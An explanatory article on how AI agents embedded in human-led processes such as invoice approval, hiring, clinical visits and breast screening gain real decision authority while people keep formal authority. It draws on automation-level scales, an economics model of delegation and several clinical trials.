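# How AI agents embedded in human-led processes shift decision authority

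## AI agents inside processes that people lead

An embedded agent is an AI system that works inside an existing process, such as a patient's visit, an invoice approval, a data analysis or a meeting. It observes events, recommends steps and can carry some of them out. People lead the process by setting the goal and making the final decision. Economists, computer scientists and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) are interested in these arrangements because they can separate formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the outcome. A person can keep formal authority while an agent that gathers the facts, proposes the answer and does part of the work gains real authority.

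Firms have fairly quickly adopted agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions rather than only returning text. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) cites one 2025 survey in which 23% of organisations had adopted it and another in which 35% had, with a further 44% planning to do so soon.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate these systems, found no standard definition of "agent" and noted that two leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of work by its expert group, describes systems that sense their surroundings, act on them somewhat autonomously, and use tools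 when a goal calls for them. The word "embedded" adds the software's place in a process, which none of these definitions covers. For example, a model that answers questions in a chat window becomes an embedded agent when a firm connects it to the invoice inbox and lets it route what arrives.

A human-led process is one in which people set the goal and have the final say. In the workplace survey behind *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (2026), 95% of participants said that a human must always confirm before an agent takes a critical business decision, and 86% wanted a human to keep ultimate authority, with the ability to intervene, override or disengage the agent. Deployed systems do not always match these preferences. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. The five in finance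 worked with automated underwriting systems that approved or denied loans, and the workers had to explain the results to customers. Those loan decisions are therefore not human-led, even though the customers deal with a person.

A session is one bounded run of a process, such as a visit, meeting, review or analysis. Its boundary determines which events an agent can observe and the point by which somebody has to decide.

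### The invoice agent

Wiles and colleagues, who tested how managers check work under different labels, illustrate the arrangement with an invented finance agent called Heath Ledger. A mid-sized firm puts it in charge of the general ledger and accounts payable, the bills the firm owes. The agent has a job title, a place on the finance team's workflow chart and a monthly performance review. Employees reach it through a shared inbox or a chat thread.

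When an invoice arrives, the agent extracts the vendor's name, the amount and the due date. It matches the invoice to a purchase order, the firm's record of what it agreed to buy, and drafts a short memo on any discrepancy, such as a missing order number, a different price or an unusual quantity. For routine cases, it prepares a packet with a summary, supporting links and a recommendation to approve, reject or hold the invoice. Without human involvement, it can route the packet to the right budget owner, ask the submitter for missing documents, or schedule the invoice for the next payment run. It cannot release the money, which requires a manager to sign off on what the agent has prepared. A session here covers one invoice from arrival to payment or refusal.

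The agent has three powers, and the firm could grant or withdraw each separately. It perceives when it reads the invoice and finds the order. It recommends when it proposes to approve, reject or hold. It acts when it routes the packet or books the payment run. An agent without the power to act could still advise, and one without the power to recommend could still sort and file invoices.

The effect of an error also depends on which power the agent was using. If it misreads an amount, everything based on that amount will be wrong, including the recommendation. A poor recommendation does harm only if the manager follows it. If the agent sends a packet to the wrong budget owner, the mistake happens before the right one has seen anything.

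### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers were working out how to divide work between people and machines long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors, emphasising how the human operator's control depends on the degree of automation. The report introduced a ten-level scale of automation that designers still cite.

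In its usual wording, the ladder starts at level one, where the computer gives no help and the person does everything. At level two the computer offers a full set of options, at three it narrows them to a few, and at four it suggests one. At five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at six it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At seven it acts and then informs the person, at eight it informs the person only if asked, and at nine only if its program determines that it should. At ten it acts without regard to the person.

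The ladder combines several things in one scale. Levels two to four describe advice, the levels above them describe action, and levels seven, eight and nine differ only in what the person is told afterwards. The invoice agent sits at different levels for different tasks. It is near level five for releasing payments, because no payment goes out until a manager approves it. It is at level seven or higher for scheduling and routing, and the exact level depends on whether anyone is told.

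Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage has its own scale from low to high automation, so a system gets four ratings instead of one. The three powers map onto these stages.

| Stage | Power | What the invoice agent does | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Perceiving | Extracts vendor, amount and due date | High |
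| Analysing information | Perceiving | Matches the purchase order, lists discrepancies | High |
| Selecting a decision | Recommending | Proposes approve, reject or hold | Middling: one option, which the manager may refuse |
| Carrying out the decision | Acting | Routes packets, requests documents, schedules payment | High for these steps, low for releasing the payment |

Analysis and selection overlap. A memo that opens with a price mismatch tilts the manager towards "hold", whatever it recommends at the end. Still, the profile shows differences between systems that the ladder hides. The radiologists whom Lee and colleagues interviewed used computer-aided detection, which flags anomalies in scans and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, so it is high on analysis and low on selection. The underwriting systems are high on selection but low on execution, because they make the decision by themselves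 and a banker then has to deliver it. The ten-level ladder has no place for that combination, because any computer on it that makes the final choice also carries it out.

More automation does not always reduce a person's control, though a single scale from human control to full automation implies that it does. If software matches invoices to orders automatically, the manager still has the same choice to make and may have better grounds for making it.

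Ladders of automation have nevertheless returned, probably because a single number is easy to write into a policy. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a firm's internally built agents by risk, traces their history from the undersea report through the 2000 model and the levels of driving automation. It then adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which are defined by the user's remaining role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for support. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when a specified risk requires approval, and an observer watches. Heath Ledger's manager is an approver for payments and at most an observer for routing. These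 levels have the same problem as the old ladder, because each level applies to a particular step and one agent can have several levels.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also uses five levels and adds a column showing who controls what. With a multi-step agent, people determine which functions exist, and the system determines which of them to use, how and when.

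### Autonomy and initiative

Autonomy is how much an agent may do without a person's approval. Feng and colleagues argue that it is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and from the range of tools it can use. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. An agent that can use only a calculator may still have high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

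Initiative is whether an agent starts an exchange or a step itself instead of waiting for a request. Mitchell and colleagues list something close to it, under the name proactivity, among the functions in which agents differ. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, makes it one of two axes in a catalogue of design patterns, with autonomy as the other, and gets four scenarios from them:

- Instruction has low autonomy and low initiative. A person prompts a chatbot, studies the reply and prompts again.
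- Delegation has high autonomy and low initiative. The agent handles a whole task independently, but only after a person has started it.
- Assistance has low autonomy and high initiative. The agent has a small supporting task and begins it unprompted, on the basis of what it observes.
- Co-creation is high on both. The agent works as a partner with broad authority and initiates actions.

A single scale of autonomy doesn't fully describe agents that assist people. Weiss's example is a chain of agents inside a text editor that monitor the user's most recent changes, identify the claims in them and offer feedback on those claims. Their task is narrow, but they determine when the writer stops to reconsider a sentence. The lowest level in the scheme of Feng and colleagues is similar. Their operator-level agent follows the user from web browser to code editor, suggesting search queries in one and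 code in the other, and executes none of its proposals until the user approves. Weiss offers these patterns as design advice for experts who can judge an AI's output, and does not measure how people respond to them. The patterns therefore show that an agent's autonomy can differ from its influence over when people reconsider their work, but not how much that difference matters in practice.

The invoice agent has high initiative throughout because it starts whenever an invoice arrives, without anyone prompting it. Its autonomy varies with the step. A firm that reviewed only the agent's permissions would see that it isn't allowed to release payments and might feel reassured, without noticing that it opens every case.

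Users have trouble telling how much an agent will do on its own. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to prompt it at all because they could not tell how much it would do in response.

### A spell-checker, a satnav and a minute-taker

Familiar software shows where the definition of an embedded agent holds and where it gets shaky.

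A spell-checker works inside a human-led process, the writing of a document. It observes each word and recommends a replacement, or makes the change itself if autocorrect is on. An old one that compares words with a stored dictionary doesn't meet the definition of an AI agent because it is hardly an AI system. A newer one that runs on a language model barely meets it, and would fail the stricter test of Mitchell and colleagues, which requires an agent to create plans suited to its context. The looser definition seems better for deciding who controls an outcome, because a writer can accept a wrong correction, usually to a single word, whether or not any planning produced it.

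A satnav tracks the car's position, takes in traffic reports, selects a route and revises it without the driver asking. It ranks high on the first three stages of the 2000 model but at zero on the fourth, because it cannot steer, so it falls outside the definition. This is slightly awkward, since many drivers follow its directions, which shows that a system can influence what happens without the power to act. If the same route planner were connected to a self-driving car, it would become an embedded agent even though its advice had not changed.

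The minute-taker is the hardest of these to classify. An agent that only transcribes a meeting does little more than perceive. If it also writes up the decisions, lists tasks with names and dates, and sends the result to everyone who attended, it is acting. It is also recommending, even without the language of advice, because it selects which remarks count as decisions and the people on the list will probably work from it. The meeting remains human-led if the chair can correct the minutes before they go out. If they go out automatically, the chair still runs the discussion, but the agent determines the first account of what the meeting decided.

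### Automation bias and the questions that follow

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the aid doesn't flag. For example, a manager might approve an invoice because an AI agent recommended it, even though the delivery note lists only half the goods. The manager might also overlook a changed bank account because the agent didn't mention it.

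The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, affects both novices and experts, working alone or in teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The EU's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, names this bias and requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of it, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for decisions that people take. The review gives little reason to expect awareness to be enough.

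Suppose Heath Ledger recommends approval, the manager signs, and the invoice proves fraudulent. Who decided to pay it? The manager had the right to refuse, but the agent read the documents, chose what went into the memo and proposed the answer. Who was persuaded, and was it by the reasons in the packet or only by the recommendation to approve? And who answers for the loss? Whoever made the decision may not be the one who answers for it. Lee and colleagues assign authority to whoever issues the consequential decision and accountability to whoever must justify it or absorb its consequences. The bankers they interviewed had accountability without authority.

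## Decision authority: the right to decide and control over the outcome

The manager who signs Heath Ledger's payment packets may refuse any of them, but she may not control what the firm pays. Economists were studying this gap between formal and real authority long before AI agents handled invoices. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) takes its examples from human hierarchies. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp the projects that divisions send them, though everyone keeps their formal right to decide.

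A person can have the right to decide without controlling the outcome when someone else is better informed. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly similar things, because she might replace his proposal with a worse one. Rubber-stamping can therefore be sensible. A later economics paper on *transferable control*, which one party can hand over but cannot commit to handing over, treats formal rights as empty when their holder lacks critical information. A contract can assign the right to decide, but it may fail to make the informed side share what it knows, since that side can always claim to know nothing useful.

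### How much the principal chooses to know

Aghion and Tirole's model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, which in economics means anyone who acts on another's behalf. They face at least three projects that look identical at the start, and at most one can go ahead. Some are bad enough that neither party would choose a project without knowing more. Each party can investigate. The principal learns what all the projects are worth with probability E and the agent with probability e, and otherwise they learn nothing. The agent then makes a recommendation and the principal decides.

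If the principal has learned the payoffs, she picks her favourite project and gets B. If only the agent has learned them, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well his choices suit her. She accepts because αB is better than nothing. If neither has learned anything, no project goes ahead and both get zero.

Learning takes effort. Aghion and Tirole leave the cost of that effort general and require only that it rise more and more steeply. A simple version is cE²/2, where a higher c means that it costs her more to find out. Her expected payoff is then

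EB + (1 − E)eαB − cE²/2

Raising E slightly makes it more likely that she gets B instead of the αeB she can expect from leaving the matter to the agent. The gain is B(1 − αe) and the extra cost is cE. She stops where the two are equal:

E = B(1 − αe)/c

This holds as long as the answer is no more than 1. The agent has real authority when he knows the payoffs and the principal doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

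Suppose B and c both equal 1 and α is 0.8, and a better agent arrives, so that e rises from 0.3 to 0.9.

| | e = 0.3 | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal makes her own informed choice, E | 76% | 28% |
| Agent's proposal goes through, (1 − E)e | 7% | 65% |
| Nothing goes ahead | 17% | 7% |
| Expected value of the decisions to her | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Cost of her effort | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Her payoff | 0.53 | 0.76 |

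The principal loses most of her control without giving up any right, and she is better off as a result. She would refuse to switch back to the old agent.

Her gain comes entirely from the effort she saves. The decisions are worth slightly less than before, even though the agent is three times as likely to know the answer. If she had kept E at 0.76, the better agent would have raised the value of the decisions to 0.93, the agent's real authority would have reached only about 22%, and her payoff would have been 0.64. So most of the shift in control comes from her decision to look less. In a firm, the manager bears the effort of checking, but somebody else bears most of the loss from a poor decision. The owners might well prefer that she had kept looking, even though she prefers the last column of the table.

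These figures assume that both parties investigate at the same time. Heath Ledger instead reports first, and its manager then decides how closely to look. In that case, as Aghion and Tirole note, e has no effect on E. The manager already has the proposal, so she compares B with αB and sets E = B(1 − α)/c, which is 0.2 here. Four out of five proposals then go through without her learning enough to judge them. When an agent reports first, greater capability therefore brings more proposals but doesn't change the manager's share of control, which depends on how far she trusts the agent's choices.

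### Alpha without private interests

The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model might favour a project because it brings him perks, shows off his ability or takes less work to carry out. An invoice agent gets none of these benefits, which is an obvious objection to applying the model to AI agents.

The objection defeats about half of the model, because the subordinate's private benefit appears only in the equation for his own effort. The principal's equation contains α and e but not the reason the agent's favourite option is worth 80% of hers to her, and a clumsy instruction can lower α as much as ambition can.

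A human subordinate investigates more when his boss interferes less, because he is more likely to get his way. Aghion and Tirole find that this gives overload an advantage, and that a boss with the best number of subordinates always has too many to supervise properly. This advantage doesn't apply to software, because its effort e stays the same however busy its manager is. Anything that makes it harder for her to become informed therefore only lowers her payoff. If c doubles to 2 in the last column of the table, her payoff falls to 0.74 and the agent's real authority rises to 77%. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give a reason to expect c to rise gradually: extended use of automated systems wears down the skills and attention that people need to oversee them.

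Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss might raise α for a human subordinate through recruitment, training or rules that restrict what the subordinate may do. A firm that buys an AI model can choose the vendor, write instructions and limit permissions, but the vendor has already done most of the training. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this stacked delegation. The firm delegates judgement to a system, and an outside company has set the limits of what that system will recommend.

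Park tested how firm those limits are with 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible answers. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can keep producing and monitor it or halt production to find the source. Each model answered 50 times under neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: a duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. Park then counted how often pressure reversed an initially cautious recommendation. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reversed in 20 of 30 cases before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in 5 of 57 after it. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reversed in 15 of 60 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60.

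The Llama comparison is the most informative because only the later training differs. However, the raw model chose the cautious answer only 58% of the time on average in those cases to begin with, so some of its flexibility may reflect a weak preference. All of these models are small, and the pressure came from general context, which is weaker than an explicit statement of the firm's priorities. A rigid model also does not necessarily have a low α, because a plant owner who wants production halted whenever contamination rises is better served by an agent that halts it even during a crisis.

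In a second experiment, Park asked the two Llama versions to rank five groups with competing claims on a firm, such as employees and customers, across eight decisions. The raw model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After training, those shares were 28% and 42%. The training probably raised α for a firm that puts its customers first and lowered it for one that puts its shareholders first. α therefore describes how well an agent fits a particular principal, and two firms using the same agent can have different values of it.

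The model also assumes that the principal knows α. A manager who has bought an agent from a vendor may have only an impression of it. Suppose she believes α is 0.8 when it is 0.5. With e at 0.9, she still sets E at 0.28 and expects a payoff of 0.76, but she gets 0.56. She wouldn't discover her mistake through routine approvals, because she doesn't learn the payoffs of the proposals she approves without checking.

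Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the same model but reverse the roles. Their AI shares the principal's aims but doesn't always find the answer, while the human employee may want something else, like a truck driver who prefers a route through a friend's town. A better AI gives the employee more reason to "fall asleep at the wheel". In their simplest case, the AI decides whenever it can and the employee's α is 0.8. The organisation is then worse off with an AI that finds the answer less than 75% of the time than with no AI. That threshold is high partly because this employee, working without an AI, makes enough effort to find the answer every time.

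Both versions can be true of the same firm. Heath Ledger's manager is a principal to the software and an agent to the owners, so her drop from 0.76 to 0.28 is good delegation in the first role and inattention in the second.

### Options, defaults and early steps

In the model, the agent makes one recommendation and the principal accepts or overrules it. An embedded agent usually does more than that before anyone decides. Suppose a firm receives 200 applications for a job, and an agent gives the recruiter a ranked shortlist of five. She may interview any applicant, on the list or not, and nobody gets an offer without her approval. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion article by the technology executive Tony Bader, uses a similar example to argue that much of the choosing happens before anyone clicks approve. Bader doesn't measure how much.

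**Choosing the options.** The recruiter can pick freely among five people, but the agent has already ruled out the other 195. If only one of the five is plausible, she has even less to decide, though the list looks the same on her screen. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for dividing research between people and AI, describes the same power in a laboratory, where whoever controls which hypotheses or evidence others see can shape a decision without having the right to approve it. Under that framework, approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. The recruiter would therefore need access to the rejected applications and time to read some of them.

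Even without that time, the recruiter has some control. Aghion and Tirole point out that an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the worst options. The recruiter could insist on proof that all five candidates hold the required licence. This works for facts she can verify, but it doesn't help her find a good candidate who never reached the list.

Being free to add options may also help less than it seems to. *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures* (Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which designers who used AI-generated images for inspiration became more fixated on existing ideas, even though they could draw whatever they wanted. A recruiter who has read five profiles of former bankers may likewise look for a sixth, although the experiment didn't cover hiring.

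**Setting the default.** A default is what happens if nobody intervenes. Suppose that on Friday afternoon the agent books interviews with its top three candidates for each vacancy unless the recruiter changes the list. If she has ten vacancies and reviews the lists for only three by then, the agent's ranking determines who is interviewed for the other seven, even though she could have changed those lists too.

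Defaults also affect the vacancies the recruiter does look at, because undoing something is harder than never starting it. Aghion and Tirole call this arrangement contingent delegation: the agent can start without approval, and the principal can stop the work later, at some loss. The principal steps in only when leaving the work alone would lose more than stopping it. If cancelling an interview means an awkward phone call, the recruiter will make it for a candidate who is clearly wrong for the job, but probably won't for one who is slightly weaker than somebody further down the list. The agent's bias therefore goes uncorrected in close cases, where it has the most room to affect the choice.

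An agent can shape a decision by settling its early steps. Before it can rank job applicants, for example, it has to turn the advert into criteria. If the advert asks for "experience in payments" and the agent reads this as five years at a bank, an engineer who built checkout systems for shops is excluded before the ranking starts. The shortlist, the interview questions and perhaps the salary range all depend on that reading. The recruiter may even have approved the criterion on the first morning, when it looked like a technicality, but to revisit it in week three she would have to reopen the search.

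Some evidence suggests that early choices matter this much. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a trial they ran with professional analysts. In an exploratory analysis, they could predict 82% of final recommendations using only which way the agent leaned on four earlier choices. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time.

### Changing the lean

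A firm could estimate how much control its agent has by counting how often people overrule it, but Aghion and Tirole warn that such counts need correcting, because a subordinate who expects a refusal doesn't make the proposal. An agent that is never overruled might be running the process, or it might only suggest what the manager already wants.

A counterfactual test separates these cases. An agent has real authority over a choice to the extent that changing its lean, the option it favours among several defensible ones, would change the outcome. With two options, A and B, the measure is

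(chance of A when the agent leans to A) − (chance of A when the agent leans to B)

with everything else about the case held fixed. Zero means that the lean makes no difference, and 1 means that it settles the matter. Imagine 100 vacancies, each with two comparable finalists, where a coin flip determines which one the agent favours. If the recruiter appoints the favoured finalist in 70 of them, the measure is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. Herdağdelen and colleagues used a coin flip in the same way, which is why their trial can separate the agent's influence from simple agreement.

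In the model, changing the agent's favourite affects the outcome only when the agent has learned the payoffs and the principal hasn't, so the test gives (1 − E)e, or 65% for the better agent in the table. The principal must not know about the change, because if she did, she would revise her view of α and look more closely.

An adviser who is always right is a harder case. In the model, α and e both equal 1, so E falls to zero, and the principal gets the full B without making any of the choices. The test gives the adviser complete real authority, even though it has never led her astray. This result depends on what she would do if the advice changed, perhaps after a software update. She has no control over the outcome if she would follow the new advice just as readily, however good the outcomes have been. But if she would notice that the reasons no longer held up and refuse, the adviser has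 little authority, because she has been following its advice only when she agreed with it.

Because this standard is restricted to leans, it does not give a thermometer authority over whether a nurse treats a fever. The nurse depends on the thermometer, but a working thermometer has only one defensible reading to give, so it has no discretion that could count as control. An agent that ranks job candidates usually has some discretion.

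Suppose a manager wants to appoint Amina, and the agent also recommends Amina. If she would have appointed Amina even against the agent's advice, the agent has no authority over the choice, although the log records another accepted recommendation. But if she would have chosen Amina without the agent, and Ben if the agent had recommended him, the test counts this as real authority. That seems right. The agent made no difference this time only because it happened to agree with her.

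The answer also depends on which step the firm tests. Swapping the top two names on the shortlist might hardly affect whom the recruiter appoints, because she reads all five profiles carefully. But changing how the agent interprets "experience in payments" could give her five different people. A firm that tested only the ranking would conclude that the recruiter controlled the outcome, and would miss the agent's influence over who reaches the shortlist.

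The test also applies to the people who configure or supply the agent. If the head of recruitment can reverse the agent's lean by adding a line to its instructions, and appointments change as a result, she has real authority over those appointments. Park's results suggest that this won't always be possible, since some recommendations hardly changed under pressure. If a vendor's update shifts the lean towards candidates with long service at one employer, and appointments shift with it at every firm that uses the product, the vendor has real authority over who gets those jobs, even though it has no formal authority over any of them.

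## Watching and interrupting: who decides what gets attention

An agent can influence a decision without recommending anything. If an agent flags one invoice in fifty, the manager will probably study that one and sign the other 49 after a glance. Under the counterfactual test, the agent has real authority over payments if flagging different invoices would change which ones the firm pays.

### When to interrupt

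An agent that watches someone work can stay silent, ask a question or step in. Horvitz showed in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) that a system can choose between these options by weighing the chance that the user wants help against how much an interruption would bother her. His example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. It then did nothing, asked whether she wanted an appointment, or opened her calendar and filled in its best guess. LookOut had high initiative but limited autonomy, since the user still had to check and save the appointment.

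Let p be the probability that the user needs help. Horvitz gives a value to each of four outcomes: the system acts or doesn't act, and the user needs help or doesn't. Only two differences between these values matter. Let b be the benefit of acting rather than staying silent when she needs help, and c the cost of acting rather than staying silent when she doesn't. Acting gains b with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so the system should act when

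pb > (1 − p)c

Collecting the terms in p gives p(b + c) > c, and therefore

p > c/(b + c)

The threshold is 0.1 if c is 1 and b is 9, and 0.5 if both are 1. When a system with the 0.1 threshold acts on cases just above it, about nine in ten of those interruptions will be needless, but interrupting is still the right choice given those values of c and b.

Horvitz treats asking as a third option with its own benefit and cost. A needless question usually has a lower cost than a needless action, but when the user does want help, asking has a smaller benefit than acting. Suppose that b and c are both 4 for acting, while asking has a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Without the option to ask, the system should act above a threshold of 0.5. With it, the system should stay silent below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.75, and act above 0.75. If a needless question had a cost of 3, both thresholds would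 move to 0.5 and asking would never be the best choice.

The values also depend on the user's situation. A user concentrating on something else loses more from an interruption, which raises the threshold, while a user in a hurry may lose more from going without help, which lowers it. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time with longer messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it.

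LookOut came with default values, but its users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. In a workplace, someone other than the user may choose the settings. Suppose an agent estimates a 30% chance that a prescription conflicts with another drug the patient takes. A clinic owner who fears lawsuits sets b at 9 and c at 1, so the agent interrupts. A doctor with a full waiting room would set both at 1, and the agent would stay silent. Both accept the 30% estimate and apply the formula correctly, but the owner's settings determine when the doctor has to stop and lose time.

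A threshold of 0.2 treats giving needed help as four times as valuable as avoiding a needless interruption, even if the person who set it never wrote down b and c or thought about it that way. The supplier also has some control, because a software update that raises the agent's estimates of p produces more interruptions at the same threshold.

### Graded alerts at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, had to make these choices for real patient visits. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes a clinician types during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built the tool and reports on nearly 40,000 visits.

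The tool runs whenever the clinician leaves an important field in the record, such as the diagnosis or medications. A green tick means it found no concerns. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

Penda set the thresholds with words and examples in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, for instance, had to trigger a red alert. Early versions also raised red alerts over gaps in the patient's history. Penda considered these alerts reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too big a change in how its clinicians took notes, so it relaxed the rule. This judgement about b and c came mainly from Penda's quality team, with feedback from clinicians. Korom and colleagues also report that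 clinicians may begin to ignore alerts when a system raises too many, so a needless alert can make the next one less useful. The simple formula leaves out this effect.

The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take back. An earlier version ran only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits.

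From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. For the other clinicians, the software recorded its alerts but didn't show them. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The last two figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without.

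The alerts had little effect at first. During the opening month, clinicians who could see them left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as those who couldn't. Penda's managers then started telling each clinician how her rate compared with her colleagues', and arranged coaching. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also made the software faster and the alerts more reliable during that month. The clinicians' formal authority hadn't changed, since they could still dismiss any alert, but their managers were now tracking how often they left red alerts unresolved.

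OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians rated written records, and the tool encouraged longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. The median visit took 16.4 minutes when clinicians had the tool and 13.0 minutes when they didn't. Among patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

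A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether patients did better when their clinicians had AI Consult. It followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Reviewers who checked the records found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI Consult group. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

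The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought their response was justified in only 28%. They erred more often by disregarding good advice than by following bad advice. AI Consult could therefore make clinicians look at a problem, but it had much less control over what they did next.

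A modest average effect can also include a few large benefits. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a Penda clinician says she would have sent one child home on any other day. She credits the tool with prompting a referral, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

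### One radiologist or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A large trial let AI help decide which ones needed the second reader. The trial's interim analysis, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, sets out the rule. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but only on examinations with scores of 8 or more. Among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, the results were:

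| Risk score | Women | Radiologists | Suspicious areas marked | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | No | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | Yes | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | Yes | 208 |

A radiologist still decided whether to call a woman back for more tests, but the software's score and the trial's cut-off determined whether a second radiologist read her images. The cut-off was a choice about b and c, with a second reading in place of an interruption. If the designers had also required two readers for scores of 8 and 9, radiologists would have done about 6,350 more readings in this group. The total would still have been about 37% lower than under standard screening, rather than the 44% in the trial. The trial can't show how many more cancers those readings would have found.

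The full trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% with double reading. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248 against 109,692), according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

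The main danger of using fewer readers is missing a cancer in an image with a low score. The trial therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers. It was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase.

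Lång and colleagues deliberately let the radiologists see the risk scores "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to call back healthy women, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. The radiologists don't seem to have followed the scores blindly. They were told to call back everyone the software placed in the riskiest 1%, except obvious false alarms, but they called back only 189 of those 490 women. Of those 189, 136 had cancer. Lång and colleagues still warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software once studies have shown that it is safe.

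### Missing what the agent doesn't flag

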